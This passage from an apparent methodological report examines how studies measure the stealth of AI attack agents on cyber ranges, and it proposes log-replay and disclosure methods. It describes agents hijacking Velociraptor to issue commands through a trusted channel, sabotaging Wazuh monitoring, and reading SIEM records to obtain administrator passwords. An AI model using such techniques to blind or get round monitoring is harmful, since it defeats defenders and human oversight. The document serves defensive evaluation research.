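Three of the four runs listed as undetected were on the enterprise range. In all three, the attacker took over Velociraptor, which still had its original password, and used it to run commands on the hosts it managed. Attackers did this in eight of the ten enterprise runs according to one passage in the paper, and in all ten according to another. Balassone and colleagues call this an emergent form of stealth, because the commands travelled through a trusted channel "invisible to network-level detection".

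That claim concerns network sensors. On the hosts, a process creation record could show Velociraptor's service starting a command shell, but Velociraptor also does this during legitimate administration, so a useful rule would have to distinguish intrusion from administration. Windows does not write such records by default, and Wazuh's forwarder does not read Sysmon's channel by default. If the range kept both defaults, the defender's SIEM had no process records to search. If an administrator had enabled either source and connected it to Wazuh, the defender had the records and failed to use them. The paper does not include enough information to tell which happened.

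The attackers also interfered with the monitoring. The technique tables list tampering with Wazuh's configuration file in one run and sabotage of both Wazuh and Velociraptor in another, which was one of the undetected runs. Even a complete description of the starting configuration would not show what the SIEM could receive by the end of such a run.

These entries conflict with the paper's statement that no experiment exhibited traditional evasion techniques. The same tables also show attackers using disguised PowerShell commands and an encrypted channel. Most of the attacks were noisy, and the statement may have been meant to summarize that. Taken literally, it is wrong, and a reader who relied on it would not think to check whether the sensors kept running throughout.

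It is still fairly safe to conclude that Opus 4.6 usually made enough noise for an AI defender expecting an attack to notice it within about two hours. The detection times do not show how stealthy the agent would be on another network, or even on the same range with different logging.

### Four detection results in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*

Most of the experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* measure how far the attacker got. In some, defenders closed off every host within minutes and the attacker captured nothing, which is good defence but doesn't require detecting the attacker. Only four runs, on the two ranges described above, have a detection result.

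| Range | Defender | Time to first detection | What the defender noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | Password guessing |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | Connections from one subnet |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | Wazuh alerts about scanning |
| Military | alias2-mini | Never, in a run of 4 hours 39 minutes | Nothing |

The two military runs best show why an undetected run needs an explanation. In the run that Opus 4.6 defended, Wazuh raised 4,157 alerts while the attacker scanned the mail servers in the DMZ, the segment that holds an organisation's public-facing servers. Opus 4.6 read the alerts and blocked the attacker 16 minutes later. The defender in the other run, alias2-mini, monitored the internal network but not the DMZ, and wrote detection rules for Windows techniques. The attacker used Linux tools and never got past the DMZ.

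Both runs used the same range, and in the undetected run the attacker still made thousands of login attempts across several mail services, so Wazuh probably raised alerts that alias2-mini did not read. But the paper gives no alert count for this run, so fewer records may have arrived. An alert count would have settled the question, and the researchers could have reported one with little effort because Wazuh keeps its alerts.

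The two defenders in the military runs may also have had different telemetry, partly because one of them fixed a sensor. Opus 4.6 renewed Velociraptor's expired security certificate, which, according to the paper, restored monitoring capability. The account of alias2-mini's run mentions no such repair.

The paper reports that alias2-mini detected the attacker on the enterprise range ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but the times it gives, about 20 minutes and about two hours, differ by a factor of six. It is also unclear which event the 20-minute figure refers to. The defender noticed suspicious connections from one subnet and blocked that subnet on the SIEM server and one other host. A table of defensive actions rates this step as effective and lists its impact as "Blocked Wazuh agent connections".

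If that phrase means what it seems to mean, the defender had cut off some of its own forwarders, and records from those hosts no longer reached the SIEM. The supposed detection would then have been a false alarm that reduced d in the detection formula to zero for part of the network. The suspicious connections at about 20 minutes could well have been real, though, because the attacker had taken over the edge firewall within 15 minutes. The paper's evidence does not rule out either account, and the claim that the smaller model detects attackers faster rests on this one event.

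The alert counts have a similar weakness. For the enterprise run with Opus 4.6, the paper reports 6,192 password guesses and 6,192 Wazuh alerts. Either Wazuh raised exactly one alert per guess, or someone used one number for both quantities. Alert counts also depend on how rules group events, so the figure is weak evidence of how conspicuous the agent was compared with agents on other ranges.

The two studies' results also differ considerably under nominally similar conditions. With Opus 4.6 on both sides of the enterprise range, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports a detection time of about two hours, while the five runs by Balassone and colleagues ranged from detection in 21 minutes to no detection. The personas used in those five runs explain part of this spread, and chance probably explains some of the rest. Two single runs with different logging settings could easily differ by as much even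 if logging had no effect.

### Instructions to be stealthy

The attackers in both studies had the same general instructions, which required them to work slowly and leave few traces. The instructions ranked noisy methods last and required the agent to ask itself before every action, "How will this appear in logs?" The agent was noisy despite these instructions. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* concludes that the experiments probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a realistic intruder, and leaves open whether prompting alone can make an agent evasive.

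This finding depends less on the unreported settings than the detection times do, because the researchers could read the attacker's commands directly and thousands of login attempts are noisy under any configuration. But it concerns one model from February 2026 in one agent framework. The operator's message also told the agent to compromise endpoints and complete the range, which gave it a reason to keep going when quieter methods had failed. On the military range, strong passwords and strict separation between segments left few quiet options, so the noise may have come partly from the difficulty of the range.

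An agent that triggers many alerts only after it gets stuck is hard to compare with other agents. Suppose agent A finds a valid password in its first hour, while agent B finds none, starts guessing, and triggers thousands of alerts. Agent B would look less stealthy, although both agents might have behaved the same way under the same circumstances.

### Logging settings inferred from the attacks

The attack accounts in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* give partial evidence of some of the logging settings. On the military range, alias2-mini searched the stored Windows logs for process-creation events, which Windows does not record by default. The paper describes the search as effective, which suggests that at least one host had recorded them at some point. The paper does not mention command lines.

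On the enterprise range, an attacker found a PowerShell transcript in Wazuh's data. Transcription must have been on for that session or for the whole machine, and Wazuh must have been recording changes to the contents of some files. The data also contained the text of commands the defender had sent to other Windows hosts. The enterprise range therefore logged more than Windows and Wazuh do by default, at least in places. Balassone and colleagues used the same ranges, so the same may be true of their runs, unless somebody changed the settings in between.

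These inferences are too incomplete to support a calculation. They show that some process or script activity left records somewhere, but not on how many hosts or whether any rule was applied to them. A few lines listing the audit policy would have been more informative than all of these inferences.

The same accounts show that detailed logging can expose passwords to the attacker, a risk the detection formula doesn't include. In the enterprise run with Opus 4.6 defending, the defender reset the passwords for the whole domain, and the SIEM recorded its commands, including the new passwords. The defender had left the monitoring system's original passwords in place, so the attacker could read the SIEM's data. It found a new administrator password there and took over the domain. In the run with alias2-mini, the transcript also contained an administrator's password.

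More detailed records thus helped the attacker as well as the defender, which limits what replay can show. An evaluator could remove the command text from the saved records of such a run and rerun the detection rules to see what they would have missed in that attack. But if the range had never logged the command text, the attacker would not have found the password there, and the attack would have gone differently. Replay is reliable only when the attacker cannot read the defender's records, or at least did not use them.

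### StealthBench and the judgement of conduct

In StealthBench, the agent attacks a small web application in a container, with no defender watching. Dawson and Wood built the 14 tasks from 11 incidents in which agents found real flaws for bug-bounty programmes, which pay people to report weaknesses, but behaved carelessly. They say every task has both a stealthy and a reckless solution.

The judges assess six kinds of failure: sending so many requests that defences are set off, leaving identifying marks in the target's logs, taking unnecessary actions, handling stolen passwords carelessly, making destructive changes, and letting working notes or internal data slip into reports. Only some of these concern being noticed. Deleting a customer's records would count as a failure even if nobody noticed. An agent could also log in once with a stolen password and satisfy all three judges, yet still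 trigger a rule about logins at unusual hours.

The agents' prompt did not mention stealth, so StealthBench measures how discreetly a model behaves without being asked to. A low score does not show that the model would be easy to detect if an attacker told it to hide. The noisy behaviour in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is more direct evidence on that question, though it comes from a single model.

The study planned 560 runs but scored 771, because the researchers repeated some passes after technical errors and kept the earlier valid runs. Runs per model ranged from 69 to 119. Each rate uses the model's own number of runs, which Dawson and Wood argue keeps the comparison unbiased, but this does not correct for the uneven spread of the extra runs over the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, ran ten times on each of the seven tasks where it had any safe successes, and between five and nine times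 on each of the seven where it had none.

A fairer comparison gives each task equal weight. The last column below averages each model's published rates over the 14 tasks.

| Model | Runs | Safe success, reported | Safe success, tasks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 53.8% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 52.5% | 44% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 50.4% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 41.1% | 35% |
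| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 40.0% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 35.7% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 34.8% | 34% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 34.8% | 30% |

The main finding that no model reaches 54% becomes stronger, because the best model now reaches only 45%. The ranking becomes less reliable. Nemotron 3 Ultra moves ahead of Qwen 3.7 Plus and now trails first place by 5 percentage points instead of about 14.

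Four tasks account for much of the low ceiling on scores. Agents solved them 65 times in 183 runs, and the judges failed all 65 solutions. With these tasks at zero, no model could score above 71% under equal weighting. All eight models may share the same bad habits, as the researchers believe, or the stealthy solution to some tasks may be very hard to carry out in this setup. For instance, the test software stops any command after 30 seconds, while some of the simulated services require a 60-second wait after too many requests. An agent can still wait by issuing several commands, but this is more awkward than waiting would be in a real attack.

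Three of the eight models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, also served as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked near the bottom, so the judges did not simply favour themselves, though this does not rule out a smaller bias. Pairs of judges agreed on 90% to 94% of verdicts, which shows that they applied the rubric similarly but not that a human expert would agree with them. The researchers leave that comparison to future work. If a judge's answer was unreadable, the verdict counted as failed and scored zero, which can only lower the results.

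The published results still show that, when nobody mentions stealth, current agents often complete a task in a way that a careful human tester would avoid. To learn whether defenders would notice, an evaluator would have to run the same agents on a range with known telemetry and compare the judges' verdicts with the alerts.

### Evasion challenges and ranges without defenders

Irregular's evasion scores, 52% for GPT-6 Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, come from a different kind of test, in which the agent faces separate challenges instead of a whole network. The suite has 22 challenges in three domains, so at most 20 can test evasion, and solving one more of those would raise the score by at least five points. The one-point difference must therefore come from averaging repeated attempts or from partial credit, and it is far too small to show that the newer model evades detection better.

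An average near 50% is also ambiguous. An agent could get it by solving half of the challenges every time or by solving each one half of the time. These two agents would pose very different problems for a defender, because the first would reliably escape certain detectors and the second would eventually trip any of them. In either case, the score predicts stealth on a real network only to the extent that the detectors and records in the challenges resemble those on that network.

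AISI's range results from early and mid-2026 do not measure stealth, because the ranges did not penalise agents for triggering alerts. If AISI saved host and network records from those runs, an evaluator could apply detection rules to them afterwards, but the result would describe agents that were not trying to hide.

AISI's staging exercise included a real commercial alerting system, which raised no alerts. The result covers one product with one set of inputs, so it doesn't provide a general estimate of how often such agents go unnoticed. It is still useful to the organisation that runs the product, which can now check which records the system received.

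### Stated and unstated settings

The ranges from CYBER RANGES are not public, and both papers withhold host names under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot look up the missing settings as they could with an open range. The researchers could probably still have published an audit policy or a list of log channels, since neither identifies a host. The Horizon3.ai study, by comparison, named the Microsoft rules it examined and counted the events from each.

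In the table, "not applicable" means that the item cannot affect a judge who reads the agent's transcript.

| Item | Balassone and colleagues | *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | Dawson and Wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model and instructions | Stated, with the personas in part | Stated | Stated |
| Defender model and instructions | Stated, partly in summary | Model and operator's message stated | No defender |
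| SIEM product and version | Wazuh 4.3.10 on the enterprise range; no version for the military range | The same | Not applicable |
| Hosts with forwarders | Eight on the enterprise range, not named; all endpoints on the military range | The same | Not applicable |
| Log channels collected | Unstated | Unstated | Not applicable |
| Windows audit policy | Unstated | Unstated; one search for process creation events | Not applicable |
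| Sysmon and its template | Unstated | Unstated | Not applicable |
| Active detection rules and alert threshold | Unstated | Unstated | Judges' rubric instead |
| Position of network sensors | Unstated; Arkime named | Unstated; Arkime named | Not applicable |
| Changes to monitoring during a run | Partly, in the technique tables | Partly, in the list of defensive actions | Not applicable |
| Start and end of the detection clock | Two differing definitions | Start stated; end not defined | Not applicable |
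| Alerts raised in each run | Unstated | Stated for two of four runs | Not applicable |
| Runs per combination | 1 | 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Material for checking the result | Summary tables and prompts | Summary tables, prompts and agent software | Transcripts, verdicts and test software |

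## Testing how far a stealth result depends on logging

A list of logging settings shows which records a defender had, but not how much the stealth score would change with other settings. An evaluator can measure that change by recording each run in more detail than an ordinary defender would, deleting what a given configuration would not have kept, and rerunning the detection rules. Twenty attacks can then yield scores for dozens of configurations, most of which were never set up on the range.

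### Replay step by step

1. Record each run as fully as the machines can bear. On a Windows range, that means a Sysmon file with few exclusions, process auditing with command lines, script block logging, and all packets from the software switches. Save the raw records and the time at which each one reached the SIEM.
2. Keep separate ground truth, starting with the command log of the software that runs the agent. If the ground truth came from the same sensors, an action that they missed would be absent from both sides of the comparison.
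3. Write each realistic configuration as a filter, a small program that takes the full record of a run and returns only what that configuration would have delivered.
4. Check each filter against the real thing. Load the actual configuration on one host, trigger a harmless event in each class, and compare the resulting records with the filter's output.
5. Run the same version of the same rules over every filtered copy and over the unfiltered one. Feed in the records in order of arrival and stop where the run stopped. If the SIEM ran these rules live on the full records, the unfiltered copy should reproduce its alerts.
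6. Match the alerts to the ground truth and calculate the same score for every copy.
7. Compare the scores run by run.

Most of the work is in the third step, where a filter may have to drop whole records, blank out fields or simulate the loss of records on the way to the SIEM.

| Configuration to imitate | What the filter does to the full record |
|---|---|
| Windows' default audit policy | Drops process creation events |
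| Process auditing without command lines | Keeps the events but blanks the command line |
| A Sysmon template | Applies the template's rules to the fields of each record |
| Forwarders on 8 of 20 hosts | Drops everything from the other 12 |
| Zeek at the internet edge | Removes packets between internal hosts, then runs Zeek on the rest |
| A small log, collected after the run | Keeps only the newest records that fit |

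The filter has to work on raw records, before any software has combined or labelled them. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) deleted raw events at random, keeping between 10% and 100% from each source, before software labelled the attack steps. It repeated every rate with five random seeds, which matters because a single draw may delete the decisive record.

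Filters can only remove records, so a replay compares each configuration with the fullest record available, which may itself have gaps. In one scenario of the same study, for example, Sysmon's network records showed connections to outside addresses but no byte counts or contents, so the researchers could not establish that data had left the network.

It is easy to score the wrong copy of a run when there are many. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* describes a safeguard in which the researchers keep the raw streams from five Linux sources and give each detector only the kind of input it was built for. They also save the commands and the hashes of all inputs and outputs, so they can reject any result that mixes data from different generations.

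*Beyond Collection* similarly compares log schemas using records of the same attacks, so no schema was tested on easier ones.

### When the attack has to run again

Replay assumes that the attack would have gone the same way under the other configuration. This assumption is reasonable if the defender only watched and the agent neither looked for sensors nor read their records.

Replaying a recorded attack with fewer records cannot fully show what would have happened if the defender interrupted the original run. Suppose an AI defender with full records notices the intruder after 30 minutes and blocks its account after 35. A replay with fewer records may show no alert in those 35 minutes, but it cannot show whether the defender would have noticed at minute 50, because by then the real attacker had lost its account. The evaluator can only treat the detection time as censored at 35 minutes, meaning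 that detection would have come later, if at all. A better plan is to record runs in which the defender raises alerts but does not respond, use replay to find which logging configurations affect detection, and then rerun the attack under those configurations with a live defender that can respond.

The agent may also react to the logging itself. It may find Sysmon when it lists the running programs and become more cautious, or it may read the SIEM's data, as the attackers in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did. The evaluator can usually tell whether the agent looked by checking the ground-truth command log. If it did, the evaluator should not use that run to estimate what would have happened without the sensor.

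Recordings for replay should come from detection-only mode, because blocking changes the run, as the chapter on EDR products explains. Testing a setting of a closed EDR product also requires running a new attack, because the evaluator cannot rerun the vendor's analysis. Replay can still show what the other sources would have caught without the product, if the filter deletes all of the product's records and alerts.

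Full logging can also slow the hosts, which was one reason Berlin and colleagues rejected it. The agent's commands may then time out, and it may try something it would not have tried on a normal machine. Timing the same scripted task under full and ordinary logging shows whether this is a concern.

An AI defender can read a filtered copy of the logs, but it may investigate differently each time. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang and colleagues compared investigations of the complete logs with investigations of the endpoint logs alone, using attack actions whose supporting records were identical in both. Without the network records, MiniMax-M3 found sufficient evidence for 40.6% of these actions, down from 62.5%, while all five GPT models found sufficient evidence for more of them. The two conditions used separate investigations, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between attempts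 by the same model. An evaluator can measure that variation by running the defender several times on the unfiltered logs.

If a rerun is unavoidable, results from a scripted attack are much easier to interpret than results from an AI agent. For example, *Reproducible and Adaptable Log Data Generation for Sound Cybersecurity Experiments* compared default Windows logging with a recommended configuration by running the same nine-step attack 20 times under each. The detection tools caught four steps in every run with default logging and six with the recommended configuration. The two additional steps were the theft of stored passwords and a registry change that starts a backdoor automatically. With default logging, the Sigma rules raised no alerts, so every detection came from Suricata's network signatures.

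The size of this effect depends heavily on which score is used. The number of detected steps rose by half, but the number of alerts rose by only about 5%, from roughly 135 to 142 per run, because the opening attack on a web server accounted for about 124 of them. The share of undetected runs was zero in both cases, so an evaluator who reported only that share would have concluded that logging made no difference.

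Even this scripted attack triggered slightly different numbers of Suricata alerts on the two laptops that hosted the experiment, which the researchers attribute to dropped packets. An AI agent's behavior varies far more between runs. An evaluator would need about 97 runs under each configuration to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between undetected shares of 40% and 60%.

### An example with 20 runs

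In an invented example, an evaluator collects three kinds of records from 20 runs of one agent: process records, Windows audit records such as logins, and network records. The evaluator then replays the same detection rules over every combination of these records.

| Process (P) | Windows audit (W) | Network (N) | Runs detected | Undetected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 | 35% |
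| Yes | No | Yes | 12 | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 10 | 50% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 9 | 55% |
| Yes | No | No | 8 | 60% |
| No | No | Yes | 6 | 70% |
| No | Yes | No | 5 | 75% |

The undetected share ranges from 35% in the first row to 75% in the last, although the agent did the same things in every row. If a publication gave only one of these two rows, its readers would conclude either that defenders usually catch the agent or that it usually escapes notice, depending on the row.

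It is harder to say how much each source contributes because the sources overlap. Windows audit records detect five runs by themselves, but they add only one if the defender already has the other two sources.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, accounts for overlap between the sources. The calculation switches on the sources one at a time and credits each with the detections it adds. Because this credit depends on the order, the calculation averages each source's credit over all six orders.

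| Order of switching on | P adds | W adds | N adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, W, N | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| P, N, W | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| W, P, N | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| W, N, P | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| N, P, W | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| N, W, P | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Mean | 5.83 | 2.83 | 4.33 |

Every row adds up to 13, so the means do too. Process records receive 45% of the credit for the detections, network records 33% and Windows audit records 22%.

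If every rule reads only one kind of record, we can calculate these shares by giving each detected run one point and dividing it equally among the sources that reveal it. Under that condition, the counts in the example imply that four runs were visible only in P, three only in N and one only in W. Two were visible in both P and W, one in P and N, one in W and N, and one in all three. P therefore receives 4 + 2/2 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 5.83. This shortcut fails if a rule needs two kinds of records at once, but the table of orders still works.

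A source's Shapley share does not predict how many detections a defender would lose by switching it off. Without process records, the detected runs would fall from 13 to 9, a loss of 4, although the share for process records is 5.83. For an administrator deciding which source to add next, the relevant number is how many more runs would be detected than with the present configuration, which may be as few as the one run that W adds to P and N. The shares also depend on how the evaluator groups the sources. If process launches and memory access counted as two sources, their shares would not necessarily add up to 5.83.

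The same calculation works for *APTInvestBench*, where the complete logs could support 97.3% of attack actions, endpoint records alone 85.3% and network records alone 37.3%. Averaging each source's contribution over the two possible orders of adding them gives 72.7 points for endpoint records and 24.7 for network records.

### One setting at a time, all combinations, or a selection

Testing one setting at a time takes the least work. The evaluator either starts with no log sources and adds one, or starts with all of them and removes one. The two methods produce different results when sources overlap. In the example, the sources detect 8, 5 and 6 runs alone, a total of 19, though only 13 different runs were detected. Removing each source in turn loses 4, 1 and 3 detections, a total of 8.

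*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) replayed a simulated attack with known ground truth, leaving out one layer of logs each time. Without control-plane logs, which are usually the records of commands that configure a system, the recall of the paper's graph-based detector fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Removing administrative workflow, identity, endpoint or data-plane records lowered recall by 3 to 8 points each. Removing traces, call logs and metrics together had no measurable effect, although they made up 14% of the log volume.

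The five measurable losses add up to between 26 and 46 points, well short of the detector's recall of 78. Much of that recall probably came from evidence that appeared in more than one layer, and removing one layer at a time cannot show how that evidence is distributed. Confirming the smaller losses also takes more than one run, because the detector's recall varied by about 4 points between ten simulated runs with complete logs.

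Testing one setting at a time can also miss a setting that works only alongside another. For example, the command-line setting works only when process auditing is on. A full factorial design avoids this by testing every combination, which shows each setting's effect with and without the others. Calculating Shapley shares requires this design.

The drawback of a full factorial design is that the number of combinations doubles with every added on-off setting. Four audit policies, five Sysmon templates, three positions for the network sensor and two lists of log channels make 120 configurations. Testing 20 recorded runs under each configuration takes 2,400 replays, or 40 hours at one minute per replay. Repeating 20 five-hour attacks under each would take 12,000 hours, about 500 days on one range. Full factorial designs are therefore realistic for replay but rarely for live attacks.

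With dozens of settings, even replay becomes too slow, but a screening design can identify which settings deserve closer study. It tests a few combinations, chosen so that each setting is on in half of them. A setting's effect is the average score with it on minus the average with it off. A standard Plackett-Burman design covers up to 11 on-off settings with 12 configurations, whereas testing every combination of 11 settings would take 2,048.

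Testing only some of the logging combinations loses information, as the three-source example shows. That example has eight combinations, counting the one with no records, and a balanced half of them consists of each source alone and all three together.

| Design | P | W | N | Sum | Combinations for 3 sources | For 10 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one source to nothing | 8 | 5 | 6 | 19 | 4 | 11 |
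| Remove one source from everything | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Screening, average effect | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Full factorial, average effect | 5.75 | 2.75 | 4.25 | 12.75 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Full factorial, Shapley share | 5.83 | 2.83 | 4.33 | 13 | 8 | 1,024 |

All five designs rank the sources in the same order here, but the screening design underestimates the effects because it cannot separate a source's own effect from the overlap between the other two. Log sources overlap a lot, so an evaluator should use screening to choose settings for a full factorial test, not as the final measurement. When there are too many sources to test every combination, the evaluator can approximate Shapley shares by averaging over a random sample of orders.

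Removing settings in groups can be quicker. If dropping ten event classes at once changes no result, then dropping any one of them from the full record won't either, provided that extra records never prevent an alert. That condition holds for rules that look for one suspicious record, but it may fail for an AI defender or a rule with exceptions. Even when it holds, one of the ten classes could matter to a defender who lacks other records.

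### Paired comparisons and intervals

Replaying the same runs under every configuration lets the evaluator count how many change from detected to undetected, instead of comparing two percentages. With all three sources, 35% of runs go undetected (95% confidence interval 15% to 59%), compared with 75% (51% to 91%) with Windows audit records alone. Because these intervals overlap, a reader comparing the percentages might conclude that the difference could be due to chance.

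In the paired comparison, eight of the 20 runs change from detected to undetected when the other two sources are removed, and none changes in the other direction. The estimated effect is 40 percentage points, with an interval of about 19 to 64. Pairing helps because a difficult or easy run affects both configurations alike. The effect of removing the records is certain for these 20 runs and these rules. The interval only shows how much the effect might differ in new runs.

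Adding configurations does not narrow the interval, because seven replays of 20 runs produce 140 results but still describe only 20 attacks. For Shapley shares or other complicated scores, the evaluator can calculate intervals with a bootstrap, which draws 20 runs at random with replacement, recalculates the score and repeats this a few thousand times. Each draw has to keep all the results of a run together. If several runs use the same attack scenario, drawing whole scenarios is safer. Wang and colleagues similarly resampled groups of attacks that came from the same reported incident.

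### Whether the ranking of agents holds

Evaluators often want to know which of two agents is stealthier, and the ranking can stay the same across logging configurations even when the individual scores change. They therefore have to check the ranking under every configuration. Suppose a second agent has also completed 20 runs on the same range.

| Records | First agent detected | Second agent detected | Stealthier agent |
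|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 5 | Second |
| W | 5 | 3 | Second |
| N | 6 | 9 | First |
| P and W | 10 | 7 | Second |
| P and N | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| W and N | 9 | 11 | First |
| All three | 13 | 13 | Tie |

With the full record, the two agents are equally visible, but each looks stealthier under some of the configurations that record less, so it would be wrong to report that either is stealthier in general.

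The reversal is also uncertain. The gap between the agents shifts by 30 percentage points between process records and network records, but the 95% interval runs from about −13 to 73. With four times as many runs and the same proportions, the interval would exclude zero. A bootstrap can show this uncertainty as the share of draws in which each agent comes first under a given configuration. When two agents are close, chance alone is likely to produce some disagreement between configurations.

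*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) reports a case in which a filter reversed the order of two results. The study tests software meant to recognise when attacks on different AI agents belong to the same campaign. Its measure, the AUC, is the chance that the software scores a true match higher than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The researchers kept the scoring method unchanged and applied it to degraded copies of the same logs.

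| Logs | Complete | Prompts removed | Tool inputs and outputs removed | Half of events removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main collection | 0.818 | 0.784 | 0.819 | 0.757 |
| LangGraph agents | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.666 | 0.647 |
| OpenClaw agents | 0.704 | 0.581 | 0.653 | 0.701 |

The software worked better on OpenClaw agents than on LangGraph agents when the logs were complete, but slightly better on LangGraph agents when the logs omitted tool inputs and outputs. The gap in favor of LangGraph is small and the study gives no interval for it, so the reversal is only suggestive. The effect of removing prompt text is clearer. For OpenClaw agents, it reduced the software's performance far more than removing half of all events did.

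Removing the timestamps had no effect only because the scoring method ignored time. Unchanged results in a replay may therefore reflect how the detector works more than how useful the records are.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Researchers in psychology and other social sciences face a similar problem, because they can prepare the same data in many reasonable ways and get different results. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen et al. (2016) proposed multiverse analysis, in which the researcher lists the reasonable options at each step of data preparation and repeats the analysis on the data set that each combination of options produces.

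"Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis" demonstrates the method on a published study of whether fertility affects women's religiosity differently depending on their relationship status. Five decisions, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile, gave 180 combinations for the first experiment, or 120 after removing those that contradicted themselves. The original analysis had found a significant effect (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 analyses found one. In a second experiment, 88 of 210 did.

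Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a closely related method. They sort the results of all reasonable analyses by size, plot them as a curve, and mark below each point which choices produced it. The plot shows how widely the results vary and which choices cause this. For the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, they identified 1,728 reasonable analyses. The estimates ranged from one death fewer to 12 more, and only 37 supported the original claim. When there are too many analyses to run, they suggest running a random sample of a few thousand.

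The table for the 20-run example is a small specification curve in this sense, with its rows sorted by score and the sources marked in each. The method extends naturally to logging. *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) includes data collection among the stages at which researchers make discretionary choices.

Simonsohn and colleagues also test whether the curve as a whole could be due to chance. They shuffle the hurricanes' names among the storms many times and rerun all 1,728 analyses after each shuffle. An evaluator could likewise shuffle the agents' names among the runs, keeping each run's results together. This tests whether the agents differ across the whole set of configurations, provided both attacked the same range under the same conditions.

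The criteria for a reasonable analysis help limit the list of configurations. A configuration should be one that a real organisation might use, and its settings have to be compatible. It should also add something new. For instance, two log sizes that both hold the entire run count as one configuration.

The analogy is limited because the 120 analyses of religiosity are rival answers to one question, whereas undetected shares of 35% and 75% can both be correct for different defenders. Steegen et al. suggest averaging the results as one possible summary when all the options seem plausible. In the 20-run example, the plain average is 55%, which is the expected undetected share for a defender who picks one of the seven combinations at random. If three in four organisations kept only Windows audit records and the rest kept all three kinds of record, the average across organisations would be 65%.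 Without an estimate of how common each configuration is, the range is more informative than any average.

The choice of configurations can still bias the result. An evaluator who wanted an agent to look stealthy could fill the list with sparse ones. It is better to fix the whole list before the test, as Simonsohn and colleagues recommend for statistical analyses. Fixing a single configuration would also prevent such selection, but it would hide how much the result depends on that configuration. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that analysts can still selectively add or omit options, and proposes collecting them from many people. Before anyone replays an attack on a cyber range, administrators and detection engineers from several organisations could submit the configurations they actually run.

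## What an assessment should disclose, and the objections

Evaluators who cannot store full records or replay them under several configurations can still publish the configuration their agent ran under. A stealth score is hard to use without it. Another team needs the configuration files to reproduce the score. Someone comparing two scores can use matching hashes to confirm that the settings were the same. A company checking whether the score would hold on its own network needs a readable description, because a hash doesn't show whether the hosts recorded file access.

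### Claims that depend on the configuration

Some results of an intrusion test hold whatever the sensors recorded, and a reader can accept them without knowing the logging settings.

| Claim | Does the reader need the telemetry configuration? |
|---|---|
| The agent took over 12 hosts | Only the settings that let a product block actions |
| The agent guessed 6,000 passwords | No, if the count comes from the agent's own command log |
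| Judges who read the transcript rated the agent careless | No |
| A defender noticed the agent in one run | Less than for an undetected run |
| The agent went undetected in 40% of runs | Yes |
| Defenders took two hours to notice the agent | Yes, including the clock settings |
| Agent A is stealthier than agent B | Yes, even if both attacked the same range, since a missing event class can favour one of them |
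| One AI defender detects more than another | Yes, because they may have had different records |

A detection is easier to interpret than a missed one, because a defender who correctly notices the agent must have received enough records, whatever the logging settings were. Evaluators who report mostly undetected runs therefore have the most reason to publish their settings.

### The disclosure list

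| Item | What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Name, version and edition of each, by type of host | Versions differ in their defaults and in the events they record |
| Sensor configuration | The complete file and its hash | A template's name identifies the file only loosely |
| Windows auditing | The policy in force, exported from the hosts, with the command-line, PowerShell and SACL settings | Group Policy may have replaced the settings that the evaluator chose |
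| Host coverage | The share of hosts that send records to the SIEM, and the roles of the others | An intruder on an uncovered host may leave the SIEM no host records |
| EDR product | Modes, exclusions, automation level, dates, and where the evaluator read the alerts | Blocking changes the attack, and one product shows different events in different places |
| Network sensor | Segments covered, results of test transfers, and the worst loss in any interval | A loss counter does not reveal traffic that never reached the sensor |
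| Forwarding | Channels collected, events excluded, and counts of dropped events | The forwarder may discard what the audit policy recorded |
| Retention | Log sizes, what the server keeps, and for how long | Nobody can check or replay records that the server discarded |
| Clocks | The measured error and the tolerance for matching alerts to actions | The tolerance affects both missed matches and false ones |
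| Changes | Updates, new settings and tampering, each with its time | The score may combine results from two configurations |

A stealth report also has to describe the detection rules or the defender, and when the detection clock starts and stops. These affect the score just as much as the telemetry settings do.

The entry on where the evaluator read the alerts comes from experience with a commercial product. Prinos and Brush recommend that researchers limit each claim about a policy to the data surface on which they measured it, and check it against the attacker's own record where possible. They also want researchers to document the product's autonomous behaviour and any configuration changes.

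An evaluator with little time could start with a table counting the records of each event class that reached the SIEM from each host during a run. One query can produce it, and it shows the combined effect of the sensor, the audit policy and the forwarder. If 16 hosts sent no process creation records in five hours, something in that chain was disabled or broken. A zero for a rarer class may only mean that the activity didn't occur, so the evaluator should trigger one harmless event of each class before the run.

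### A filled-in example

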